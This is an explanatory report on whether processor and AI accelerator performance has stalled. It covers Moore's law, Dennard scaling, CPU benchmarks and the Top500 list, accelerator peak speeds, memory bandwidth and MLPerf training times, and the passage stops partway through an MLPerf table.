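# Has computing hardware progress stalled, and what would a plateau mean for AI compute?

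## What processor performance means and how AI depends on it

A processor is a chip that carries out the instructions of a computer program. For several decades, each generation of processors was much faster than the last at about the same price, and it ran existing programs faster without anyone rewriting them. Part of that improvement ended in the mid-2000s, part slowed, and part continues, so people looking at different figures can disagree about whether computing hardware has stalled. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies build AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on accelerators, chips designed for the matrix arithmetic that AI uses. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for drawing images, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

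### Transistors and Moore's law

The basic part of a processor is the transistor, an electrically controlled switch. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others, the source and the drain. A few transistors can form a circuit that computes a simple logical function, such as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. Combinations of these circuits add, multiply and store numbers. A chip, or integrated circuit, has many transistors on a single piece of silicon.

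Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors a manufacturer can economically put on a chip doubles about every two years. It started as a claim about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reasoned that adding components to a piece of silicon lowers the cost per component until defects ruin so many chips that the cost rises again. He put the number of components that minimized this cost at 50 in 1965, noted that it had roughly doubled every year, and projected 65,000 for 1975. He based the projection on a line through only five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

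The projection held up well, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth into its causes to see whether it could last. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 since 1959 and finer lines for about 32. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness" in circuits and devices, mainly to designers using less of the surface for isolation and wiring and more for working components. Chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, but the newest designs already packed components almost as tightly as was practical, so Moore expected cleverness to add another factor of four at most. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to two by the end of the decade.

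Whether Moore's law still holds depends on which version is meant. Asterisk magazine, using estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies, reported in 2023 that transistor density was still growing exponentially but that the cost per transistor had stopped falling in 2011. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) mentions 2010 and 2014 as possible end dates, and adds that Intel, which Moore co-founded, still promotes the law. The earlier dates are more plausible under Moore's original criterion, because it included price.

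### Dennard scaling and its end

Adding transistors does not by itself make a processor faster, and it makes the processor hotter unless another change offsets the heat. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed how to avoid this. The manufacturer divides all of a transistor's dimensions and voltages by a factor κ, and increases the concentration of the impurity atoms that give the silicon its electrical properties by the same factor. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like a scaled copy of the large one. The team built transistors with κ = 5, and after rescaling, their measured curves of current against voltage closely matched those of the larger transistor.

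The benefit for a whole chip follows in a few steps. The energy that a circuit uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it takes to change the voltage) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by κ and the square of the voltage by κ², so the energy per switch falls by κ³. The circuit also switches κ times faster, which allows a faster clock, the signal that paces the processor's steps. And κ² times as many circuits fit into the same area. Multiplying these together gives the power per unit area:

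κ² (circuits) × κ (switches per second) × 1/κ³ (energy per switch) = 1

The heat per unit area does not change. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical κ for one generation of manufacturing, so each generation offered twice the transistors and a clock 1.4 times faster for the same heat. This relation is called Dennard scaling.

Dennard scaling depended on voltages continuing to fall, and leakage stopped them. A transistor in its off state should pass no current, but heat gives some electrons enough energy to get over the barrier anyway. The number that do grows exponentially as the barrier gets lower. Engineers express the barrier's height as a threshold voltage, and according to the National Research Council, each 100-millivolt reduction in the threshold multiplies the leakage by about ten. With thresholds around 800 millivolts,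 the leakage was too small to matter, and designers could lower them for years without a noticeable penalty. By the generation that the industry labels 90 nanometres, in the early 2000s, leakage had begun to affect the power consumption of the whole chip. Designers could not lower the threshold much further, and bringing the supply voltage closer to a fixed threshold would have slowed the transistors. Dennard and colleagues had reported in 1974 that the behaviour below the threshold "does not scale as desired", but for thirty years thresholds were high enough that this did not matter.

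The Shape of Code adds that the insulating layer under the gate leaks badly once it is less than about seven atoms thick. New insulating materials such as hafnium oxide dealt with that problem in 2007, and transistors kept shrinking. There was no comparable fix for the voltage, which has been hard to reduce below about one volt. The table shows what one generation of shrinking does with and without the voltage reduction. The figures are relative to the previous generation and follow from the scaling rules with κ = 1.4.

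| Quantity | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2 | 2 |
| Energy per switch | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Heat per unit area, same clock | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Heat per unit area, clock 1.4 times faster | 1 | 2 |

With a fixed voltage, the manufacturer can still double the number of transistors, but running them all at the faster clock speed doubles the heat. By then processors were already close to 130 watts, which the National Research Council treats as the limit for air cooling, so clock speeds levelled off while transistor counts kept rising. Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010) and the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* both date this change to about 2005, while The Shape of Code dates it to 2007.

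According to the Simons Foundation, engineers instead used the extra transistors for operations that do more work per clock cycle, faster access to memory, and several processors, now called cores, on one chip. Multiple cores make efficient use of limited power because a simpler, slower core needs less energy per instruction. The National Research Council uses Intel's design data to illustrate the opposite approach of building a more complex, faster core. With manufacturing improvements factored out, the Pentium 4 was about 6 times faster than the older i486 but consumed 23 times the power.

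### The measures that get confused

Single-thread performance is how fast one core runs one sequence of instructions, and for most of computing history it was simply what people meant by a computer's speed. Three quantities determine the running time of a program:

time = number of instructions ÷ (instructions per clock cycle × clock cycles per second)

Single-thread performance can therefore still improve somewhat when clock speed is flat, because designers can raise the number of instructions completed per cycle or improve the software that translates programs into instructions. But it grew much more slowly after the mid-2000s. Peak figures also overstate typical performance. The National Research Council notes that IBM's Power 7 could complete six instructions per cycle at its peak, while sophisticated cores of that kind averaged only slightly more than one on many real programs.

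Total throughput is the amount of work a chip or a whole machine completes per second across all its cores. It can grow quickly while single-thread performance hardly changes, but only programs that divide into independent pieces benefit. If half of a program's work must run in order, extra cores can never make the program more than twice as fast. AI is among the workloads that benefit most, because it relies on multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two large matrices takes a huge number of multiplications and additions, most of which can run at the same time, and a GPU is largely an array of small arithmetic units that perform them in parallel.

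A chip's throughput for AI is measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on numbers with fractional parts (FLOP) that it performs each second. A FLOP/s figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits used to represent each number. Using fewer bits allows more operations per second but reduces accuracy. In the chip data of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Nvidia's 2020 A100 accelerator reaches about 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 3.1 × 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers on its dedicated matrix units. The second figure is sixteen times the first on the same chip, so comparing an old chip at 32 bits with a new one at 16 would overstate progress over time.

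Price-performance is computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar. A chip that is twice as fast but costs twice as much has the same price-performance. Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule, or equivalently FLOP/s per watt. It determines how much computing a data centre can do with a given electricity supply. These measures can improve at different rates. For GPUs used in machine learning, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, price-performance every 2.1 years and energy efficiency every 3.0 years.

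Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. Arithmetic units sit idle when they have no data, so bandwidth can hold a chip's useful speed well below its advertised speed. How often this happens depends on how much work the chip does with each number it fetches. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² input numbers, so for large matrices the chip can use each number many times. When a trained model writes an answer for a single user, bandwidth is a much tighter limit, because the chip must fetch nearly all of the model's parameters for every fragment of text and uses each one roughly once. Asterisk reported that the peak bandwidth of standard memory had grown 30-fold in twenty years while arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap for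 accelerators, which use more expensive stacked memory with higher bandwidth.

The National Research Council concluded that no single measure adequately describes computers for all their uses. Kressel, of the investment firm Warburg Pincus, agrees in an essay for the OECD, *The end of Moore's Law?*, and so argues that fears of stagnation are premature, since packaging and chip architecture continue to improve as transistor shrinking nears its limit. This is a fair argument about whole systems, but it should not reassure someone whose program runs on one core.

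### Three meanings of "stalled"

Even for a single measure of performance, "stalled" can mean three things. One is that the measure no longer rises, which has been nearly true of clock speed since the mid-2000s.

A plateau more often means slower growth than a complete stop. In 1975, for example, Moore revised his forecast from doubling every year to doubling every two years. Over a decade, the first rate multiplies a quantity by 1,024 and the second by 32. Even the slower rate would be fast growth in most other industries.

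The kind of stall that is easiest to miss is one in which performance still rises, but from sources that will run out. In the 1990s, for example, clock speeds rose faster than transistors improved because designers also cut the amount of logic a processor had to complete in each clock cycle. The National Research Council finds that the length of a cycle, measured in units of a standard circuit delay, fell from 60–90 at the end of the 1980s to 12–25 in 2003–2004. Further cuts added little speed and a lot of heat, so that source of growth was gone. Anyone extrapolating the clock-speed curve in 2000 would have seen no sign of this in it. Lower precision is a similarly limited source of growth, since a designer who has gone from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8 has only a few halvings left.

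Sources report growth sometimes as a yearly percentage and sometimes as a doubling time. For a yearly growth rate g, the conversion is:

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit speed of AI chips has grown 36% a year. At that rate, speed doubles about every 2.3 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.36, or 0.693 ÷ 0.307) and grows about 22-fold in a decade.

### From chips to training compute

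Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one AI model. AI forecasters care about chips because training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and models trained with more of it have consistently performed better. If chips stopped improving, developers could maintain that pace only by other means, mostly by spending more.

Two identities make the dependence exact. One counts the hardware, and Asterisk gives it in nearly this form:

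training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak that a real workload achieves. It is always below 100% because chips wait for memory and for each other. Asterisk put it at 30–75% at best, falling as the number of chips rises. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, each with a 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at an assumed utilisation of 40%.

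The other identity counts money:

training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

Here FLOP per dollar counts operations actually performed, so it already includes utilisation and how long the owner uses the chip. If each chip in the example costs $30,000 and lasts four years, it performs about 5 × 10²² FLOP over its life, or 1.7 × 10¹⁸ per dollar. The run uses 10,000 chips for 100 days of those four years, which accounts for about $20.5 million of their purchase price. Multiplying that amount by FLOP per dollar gives the same 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A real budget would also include electricity, buildings, networking and staff.

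Because the terms multiply, if one stays constant, any growth must come from the others. A hardware plateau, meaning several years in which the price-performance and energy efficiency of AI chips hardly grow, would keep FLOP per dollar nearly constant apart from gains in utilisation. Developers could still buy more chips or run them for longer.

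## Benchmark records of general-purpose processors and supercomputers

The view that hardware has already reached a plateau is based mainly on general-purpose processors, or central processing units (CPUs), which run ordinary software on laptops and servers. People compare CPUs by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programs, on many machines. The longest records are the SPEC scores that manufacturers submit, the PassMark scores that PC owners upload and the Top500 list of supercomputers. Performance growth has slowed since the 1990s, but the size of the slowdown depends heavily on which machines a record covers.

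### How the SPEC integer benchmark works

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, has run CPU benchmarks since 1989. Its integer benchmark consists of programs that work mostly with whole numbers, as much everyday software does. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (Wang, Furman and colleagues, 2024) lists ten programs in the 2017 version, including a C compiler, a Perl interpreter, a route planner, data and video compressors, and programs that play chess and Go. The ratio for each program is a reference time set by SPEC divided by the time the machine takes, so a machine that needs half the reference time gets a ratio of 2. The overall "speed" score is the geometric mean of these ratios. SPEC has a separate "rate" score for throughput.

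A geometric mean limits the influence of any one program but does not remove it. The 2006 version had twelve programs, and compilers learned to optimize a loop in one of them, libquantum. Some machines reached ratios above 10,000 on libquantum, while their ratios on a more typical program stayed below about 50. Making one of twelve programs a hundred times faster raises the overall score by 47%, even if the other eleven run no faster. SPEC dropped libquantum in 2017.

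SPEC replaces the whole suite every several years, and scores from different suites are not comparable. In Wang and colleagues' data, the highest speed score is 3,108 on the 2000 suite and 12.4 on the 2017 suite, although the later machines are much faster. To link two suites, analysts take the machines that manufacturers tested on both, divide each machine's new score by its old one, and use the geometric mean of these ratios as a conversion factor. Wang and colleagues also tried a regression on the old score and hardware details. It predicted the new scores better for two of the three links but slightly worse for the latest one, so they kept the simpler method.

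Derek Jones, who writes the blog The Shape of Code, links the suites with a fitted curve instead. In The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025), he used 780 systems with scores on both suites to obtain:

2017 score = 0.15 × (2006 score)^0.94

Because the exponent is below one, a machine that is twice as fast on the 2006 suite comes out only 1.92 times as fast on the 2017 suite, so the choice of method slightly affects the measured growth. Changes in the suites' contents create more uncertainty. Only the C compiler and the Perl interpreter appear in every suite since 1995, so comparisons over thirty years are mostly between machines doing different work.

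### Two estimates of the slowdown

Jones's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (The Shape of Code, 2025) estimates the growth within each suite's lifetime. John Hennessy and David Patterson, who wrote a standard textbook on computer architecture, produced the most widely quoted alternative. They also used SPEC integer scores but followed the leading processors of each period. The table converts both series into doubling times.

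| Series | Suite or years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, all submitted machines | 1992 suite | 26.2% | 3.0 years |
| | 1995 suite | 25.9% | 3.0 years |
| | 2000 suite | 14.2% | 5.2 years |
| | 2006 suite | 13.9% | 5.3 years |
| | 2017 suite | 10.5% | 6.9 years |
| Hennessy and Patterson, leading processors | up to 2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| | 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
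| | 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| | 2015–2018 | 4% | 17.7 years |

In the first series, the growth rate falls by a little more than half, but the average desktop of 2025 is still over 100 times faster than that of 1992. The first tenfold gain took about ten years and the next about twenty. Judged by the second series alone, CPUs had almost stopped improving by 2018.

For the 1990s, the Hennessy and Patterson figure is closer to what a PC buyer would have seen. In *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, Preshing (2012) drew a line by eye through the scores of mainstream chips such as the Pentium and Athlon. The line rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, or 52% a year, and then 4.6-fold over the next eight years, or 21% a year. Jones's lower figure probably reflects the mix of machines. Until 2002, manufacturers also submitted scores for workstations costing $10,000 or more, some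 of which were up to eight times faster than PCs at floating-point arithmetic. If PCs were catching up with these workstations, the average over all machines would have grown more slowly than PC scores did.

The gap in recent years is due more to the different periods the figures cover. The 4% figure covers only three years, and a few disappointing products can pull down the average over so short a period. Jones's figure for the 2017 suite also includes the years since then. Wang and colleagues fitted one curve to the scores since 1995 and allowed the doubling time to change along it. On their curve, the doubling that ended in October 2020 took 66 months, or about 13% growth a year, and the next should take 78 months, or about 11%. These rates are close to Jones's. The forecast is weak evidence of further slowing, because the type of curve they chose, with the parameters they found, always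 flattens over time. But the past scores are enough to show that the slowdown to 4% a year was temporary.

Single-thread performance has probably grown by even less than 10.5% a year. Modern compilers can automatically split some loops across several cores, and SPEC allows this in its speed tests if the tester discloses it. Wang and colleagues found that 99.93% of the 2017 speed results came from machines using this automatic parallelism. The average machine in their data had one core in the 1995 suite, 8 in the 2006 suite and 16 in the 2017 suite. In their regression, parallelism is associated with scores about nine times higher, but the regression leaves out the test date. Since newer machines are both faster and more likely to use parallelism, much of that difference must come from other improvements. Preshing checked the effect more directly by removing the six programs that benefited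 most from parallelism. Including them raised the 2006 scores by at most 25%, which is small compared with a 4.6-fold gain. The distortion could be larger today, since the average machine in the 2017 suite had twice as many cores.

Very little of the growth since the mid-2000s came from clock speed. In Preshing's data, a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 from 2004 has an adjusted score of 8.1, and a 3.07 GHz Core i3 from 2010 has 24.3, three times as high. Jones analyzed 9,161 results from the 2017 suite to find the cause of later gains. In his regression, the difference between the slowest and fastest clocks in the sample (1.7 and 4.7 GHz) changes the score by about 22%, while a similar relative difference in memory bandwidth doubles it. The Shape of Code may overstate the effect of memory, because the regression groups processors only by family name. A family such as Intel's Xeon Gold spans several generations,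 and the newer generations have both faster memory and better cores.

Growth in microprocessor performance per dollar also slowed, from 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 to 29% between 2004 and 2008 and 8% between 2008 and 2013. At 8% a year, performance per dollar takes nine years to double.

### The PassMark drop of early 2025

PassMark Software makes PC benchmarking tools and publishes the average CPU scores of its users' computers. In February 2025, its yearly averages showed a decline for the first time since the record began in 2004. Tom's Hardware's *PassMark sees the first yearly drop in average CPU performance* (2025) reports that the desktop average fell 0.5%, from 26,436 to 26,311, and the laptop average fell 3.4%, from 14,632 to 14,130. In 2024, the averages had risen 9.5% for desktops and 13.9% for laptops, according to Club386's *Average CPU performance falls for first time in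 over 20 years* (2025).

Notebookcheck's *New AMD and Intel chips fail to prevent first-time CPU performance stagnation* (2025) pointed out that the comparison set about six weeks of 2025 against all of 2024, which made it weaker than the headlines suggested. PassMark replied that it did not recall seeing such an effect at the start of earlier years. It suggested that people might be buying cheaper or more power-efficient computers, or that Windows 11 or unwanted preinstalled software might be slowing machines down. Any of these explanations could be true even if no new chip were slower than the one it replaced.

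The 2025 figures cover 47,810 desktops and 25,541 laptops, so random error is unlikely to explain the drop. But the sample consists of whichever machines people own and decide to test, so the average can fall even when chips improve. Suppose half of the users have a chip that scores 20,000 and half have one that scores 40,000, for an average of 30,000. The next year both chips improve by 5%, but only 40% of users choose the faster one. The average is then 0.6 × 21,000 + 0.4 × 42,000 = 29,400, which is 2% lower.

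Purchases can shift by much more than that. Sims (2026), in *Amazon sold 60% fewer CPUs than a year ago*, reports that Amazon's US site sold about 26,100 desktop CPUs in January 2026, against 63,840 a year earlier. AI data centres had bought so much memory that the type AMD's newest chips require had become very expensive. Many buyers chose older chips that work with an older, cheaper type, and sales of one such chip, the Ryzen 7 5800X, nearly doubled. If those buyers run PassMark, they lower the average for reasons unrelated to what manufacturers can build.

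PassMark's record of the fastest chip avoids this problem, and it too was flat from 2023 to early 2025. But it rises in jumps because it depends on a single product. The top desktop score rose by 58.6% in 2023, when AMD launched the Threadripper Pro 7995WX, a workstation processor with many cores, and could not rise again until a faster chip came out. Even with two flat years after that jump, the average gain over the three years was about 17% a year.

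### Supercomputers

The Top500 project has ranked the world's fastest known supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Machines are ranked by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark that consists of solving one very large system of linear equations (Our World in Data). The ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic and measures the throughput of a whole machine, so a higher score can come from better processors or from more of them. The table gives the combined speed of all 500 systems and the speed of the slowest.

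| List | All 500 systems, FLOP/s | Slowest system, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1.17 × 10¹² | 4.22 × 10⁸ |
| June 2018 | 1.21 × 10¹⁸ | 7.16 × 10¹⁴ |
| Mid-2021 | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.52 × 10¹⁵ |
| November 2025 | 1.50 × 10¹⁹ | 2.57 × 10¹⁵ |
| November 2026 | 1.96 × 10¹⁹ | 2.86 × 10¹⁵ |

The figures for 1993 and 2018 come from slides by TOP500 (2018), those for 2021 from slides published by NLA Group (2021), and those for 2025 from *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026). eWeek's *China's Tianhe-2 Still World's Fastest Supercomputer* (2014) gives a total of 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for November 2013, near the start of the slowdown. The total grew by about 82% a year from 1993 to November 2013, doubling every 14 months, and has since grown by about 40% a year, doubling every 25 months.

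The slowest system has fared much worse. According to eWeek, its speed grew by 90% a year between 1994 and 2008 and by about 55% a year in the years after that. The figures in the table imply growth of about 29% a year from 2018 to 2021 and only 12% since. The Register reported in 2014 that the list's compilers were already calling the overall growth rate a historical low.

The slowdown reached the bottom of the list in June 2008 but the total only in June 2013. Erich Strohmaier, who co-authors the list, traced both to the end of Dennard scaling, which had stopped clock speeds from rising (The Next Platform, 2019). By his account, systems near the bottom tend to belong to companies, which are sensitive to price. When new machines offered less extra speed for the money, companies bought smaller ones or kept what they had. The largest systems mostly belong to government laboratories with steady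 budgets, which saved for an extra year or two to buy bigger machines. That kept the total growing for five more years, but the laboratories could not keep lengthening the wait. The average age of a system on the list rose from 7.6 months to more than 15.

Electricity also limits larger purchases. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, notes that an operator whose machine needs more power than the building can supply must find a new site, wait for more efficient hardware or rent computing elsewhere. The largest power draw on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 in 2017. LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the list since June 2026, draws 42 megawatts. Some of the growth in the total therefore comes from larger machines that use more electricity rather than from better processors.

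LineShine, at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, also supplied nearly half of the 31% rise in the total between November 2025 and November 2026. In the last six months of that period the total rose by only 4.4%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The November 2026 list had 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and the top ten did not change (TOP500, 2026).

ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the list's organizers blame the small number of new machines in 2026 on AI companies buying the memory and other components that new supercomputers need. That is a plausible reason for what could otherwise look like the clearest sign of a stall in any of these records. It explains less of the weak growth at the bottom of the list, which goes back to at least 2021 and fits the longer slowdown that Strohmaier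 described.

Progress in general-purpose computing has slowed greatly but not stopped. SPEC scores still rise by roughly 10% a year, which doubles them in about seven years, compared with two years or less in the 1990s. These benchmarks can't establish whether AI chips have stalled. SPEC's integer programs do almost none of the matrix arithmetic that AI depends on, and PassMark's averages cover the CPUs people happen to own. The Top500 is more relevant, since 58% of its systems now contain accelerators, but it ranks them on 64-bit arithmetic, while AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer. Many of the largest AI clusters are also missing from the list.

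## Benchmark records of AI accelerators

The two main performance records for accelerators are the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets and the times that whole systems take to train or run a real model. Both show gains through 2026, typically of around 40% a year. But memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, and some new chips are slower at high-precision arithmetic than their predecessors.

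### Peak speed and energy efficiency

The figure of 36% annual growth in 16-bit speed comes from an Epoch AI dataset of over 180 accelerators. A chip qualifies if someone has trained a notable AI model on it, if a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning, or if its manufacturer clearly designed it for that purpose. Most of the speeds come from datasheets. The list includes gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, as well as the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules.

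Other samples give somewhat different rates. R&D World quotes 43% a year from Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on AI trends. Over a decade, that would be a 36-fold gain, compared with 22-fold at 36% a year. Nvidia's leading data-centre chips in Epoch AI's table have also improved faster than 36% a year since 2017. The speeds below are for 16-bit arithmetic on the chips' matrix units, in TFLOP/s (10¹² FLOP/s).

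| Chip | Release | Peak, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | June 2017 | 120 |
| A100 | May 2020 | 310 |
| H100 | September 2022 | 990 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | March 2024 | 2,200 |
| Blackwell Ultra | August 2025 | 2,500 |

This is about a 20-fold gain in eight years, or roughly 45% a year. The gains vary from chip to chip. Blackwell Ultra is only 14% faster than the B200, but the two steps since the H100 together average 37% a year. AMD's MI300X of 2023 was more than three times as fast as its MI250X of 2021, but the MI325X of 2024 had the same peak as the MI300X. Google's newest TPU, the seventh-generation Ironwood, reaches 2,300 TFLOP/s, five times the v5p of 2023 and almost level with Blackwell Ultra. The newest chip in Epoch's table is from October 2025, so the table does not yet include Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell Ultra. The timed tests below are better evidence for Rubin.

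Energy efficiency has improved at a similar rate. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs doubled every two years. That is faster than the three-year doubling in Epoch's older study of GPUs, perhaps because Rahman followed only the leading chips. The most efficient chip, Meta's MTIA, performed up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt at 16 bits, against 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100, but its peak speed was less than a fifth of the H100's.

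Rahman's estimate predates Blackwell's arrival in data centres, and there is reason to doubt that efficiency has kept up with speed since then. Nvidia says its GB300 systems, which use Blackwell Ultra, outperform the older GB200 systems because they have more memory and "a larger power budget". A chip that was 1.5 times as fast but drew 1.2 times the power, for example, would be only 25% more efficient.

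### Arithmetic that became slower

Some peak figures have fallen in newer chips. At ordinary 32-bit precision, the H100 reaches 67 TFLOP/s and the newer B200 reaches 62. The drop at 64 bits is much larger, from about 67 TFLOP/s on the H100's matrix units to little more than 1 TFLOP/s on Blackwell Ultra.

The decline is a design choice. AI hardly uses 64-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia used the chip area for low-precision circuits instead. The few 64-bit steps left in AI software are also disappearing. In one training program, Nvidia's engineers found such a step in the code that decides which section of the model should process each piece of text. Switching it to 32 bits and merging several small operations made that code run five times faster.

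The loss matters to scientists who simulate physical systems, because many of their programs need 64-bit precision. Because the Top500 list uses a 64-bit test, a move from the H100 to Blackwell Ultra would also appear there as a large drop in measured performance.

### Peak speed and real speed

Even the figures that rise overstate what a chip can do. *Democratizing AI* (2025) compared advertised and measured speeds on two supercomputers by multiplying square 16-bit matrices with between 1,024 and 65,536 rows. This test is close to the best case for an accelerator because it involves no communication with other chips. On Perlmutter, which uses Nvidia's A100, the best result was 280 TFLOP/s, or 90% of the advertised 312. On Frontier, the best result for one half of an AMD MI250X was 125 TFLOP/s, or 65% of the advertised 191.5. The A100's advertised speed was 1.6 times that of half the AMD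 chip, but its measured speed was 2.2 times as high. Peak figures are therefore more reliable for comparing one manufacturer's successive chips than for comparing manufacturers. Complete training runs achieve a smaller share of the peak, for reasons the next section covers.

### The gap between arithmetic and memory

A chip also falls short of its peak when its memory cannot supply data fast enough. The specifications of Google's TPUs show how this problem has grown. The last column shows peak speed divided by memory bandwidth, which is the number of operations the chip must perform on each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy.

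| TPU | 16-bit peak, TFLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | FLOP needed per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 46 | 600 | 77 |
| v3 | 123 | 900 | 137 |
| v4 | 275 | 1,228 | 224 |
| v5p | 459 | 2,765 | 166 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 2,300 | 7,370 | 312 |

From TPU v2 to v7, speed rose 50-fold and memory bandwidth about 12-fold, so the chip needs about four times as many operations per byte to run at full speed. Most of that increase happened by v4. Google then more than doubled the bandwidth in v5p, which lowered that requirement for one generation.

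For training, the effect is modest, because the chip reuses each number many times when it multiplies large matrices. If each number crosses the memory connection once, the chip reads two matrices and writes one. With n rows and columns, that is 6n² bytes at 16 bits for 2n³ operations, so the work per byte is:

2n³ ÷ 6n² = n/3 FLOP per byte

A v2 needs matrices with about 230 rows to reach its peak by this measure, and a v7 needs about 940. The main matrices in a large language model have thousands of rows, so most of the arithmetic in training still meets this requirement.

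Training also has steps that do little work on each number, such as adding two lists together. These speed up only as fast as the memory does. Suppose a v2 spends 90% of its time on large matrix multiplications and 10% on such steps. On a v7, the multiplications run 50 times faster and the other steps 12 times faster. The whole job runs about 38 times faster, and the memory-bound steps grow from 10% to 31% of the time. Programmers can recover some of this time by merging a memory-bound step with the multiplication before it, so that the intermediate results never leave the chip. Nvidia reports that such merging, together with a change that removed waits for the CPU, sped up training of one large model by more than 8% and nearly doubled the training speed of a smaller one.

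Memory bandwidth limits text generation for a single user far more, because the chip performs only one multiplication and one addition with each parameter it fetches for a token (a fragment of text). At 16 bits, that is two operations on two bytes, or 1 FLOP per byte. A v7 needs 312 FLOP per byte to reach its peak speed, so it runs at about 0.3% of that peak. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB, so memory bandwidth alone limits a v2 to 43 tokens per second and a v7 to 526. The v7 is therefore 12 times faster for this user, and its gains in arithmetic speed beyond that make no difference.

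Operators get around this by serving many users at once, since the chip can fetch a parameter once and apply it to everyone's text. A v2 needs about 77 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy, and a v7 needs about 312. But the chip must also fetch each user's stored conversation data separately, and larger groups make each user wait longer. In practice, the gain from v2 to v7 for text generation should be between 12-fold and 50-fold.

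Some newer designs avoid the bottleneck by keeping the model in SRAM, fast memory on the chip. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that external memory bandwidth is a poor measure of these chips' performance, and that forecasters can no longer extrapolate a single trend line for AI hardware. It is right about SRAM chips, but SRAM holds much less data than external memory, so a large model needs many chips. According to Epoch AI, most spending on AI hardware still goes to Nvidia's GPUs, and Nvidia's large data-centre GPUs use external memory.

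### MLPerf and the gain per chip

Timed tests capture memory, networking and software as well as arithmetic. The main ones for AI are the MLPerf benchmarks, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* says the training tests measure how fast a system can train a model to a target quality. In the main "closed" division, everyone trains the same reference model, but companies can use lower precision if the model still reaches the target. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes a separate set of inference tests, which measure how quickly systems run trained models.

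Headline times can mislead because companies enter systems of very different sizes. Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta, is a good example because it appears in three successive rounds. The first two times below come from Nvidia's reports on its best results, and the last two from CoreWeave, a cloud company. Chip-minutes are the number of chips multiplied by the time in minutes.

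| Round | System | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 512 Blackwell Ultra | 5.2 | 2,662 |
| June 2026 | 1,024 GB200 | 4.46 | 4,567 |
| November 2026 | 72 GB200 | 13.70 | 986 |
| November 2026 | 72 Rubin | 7.16 | 516 |

Between the first two rounds, Nvidia's best time improved by 14%, but the system had twice as many chips and used 72% more chip time. The improvement came from scale. Between June and November 2026, chip-minutes fell by a factor of 8.9, which looks like spectacular progress until one separates it into two parts:

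8.9 = 4.6 (72 GB200 chips instead of 1,024) × 1.9 (Rubin instead of GB200)

Only the factor of 1.9 measures the new chip's improvement. The factor of 4.6 comes mostly from dividing a small model's training among too many chips, which then spend much of their time exchanging results. It may also include some software improvement between the rounds.

Larger models can spread across more chips with less waste. The November 2026 round included DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that uses only some of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The times below come from Nvidia (2026), Google, CoreWeave and *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

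| Chip | Number of chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 8,182 |
| GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,223 |
| GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,131 |
| Rubin | 256 | 17.65 | 4,518 |
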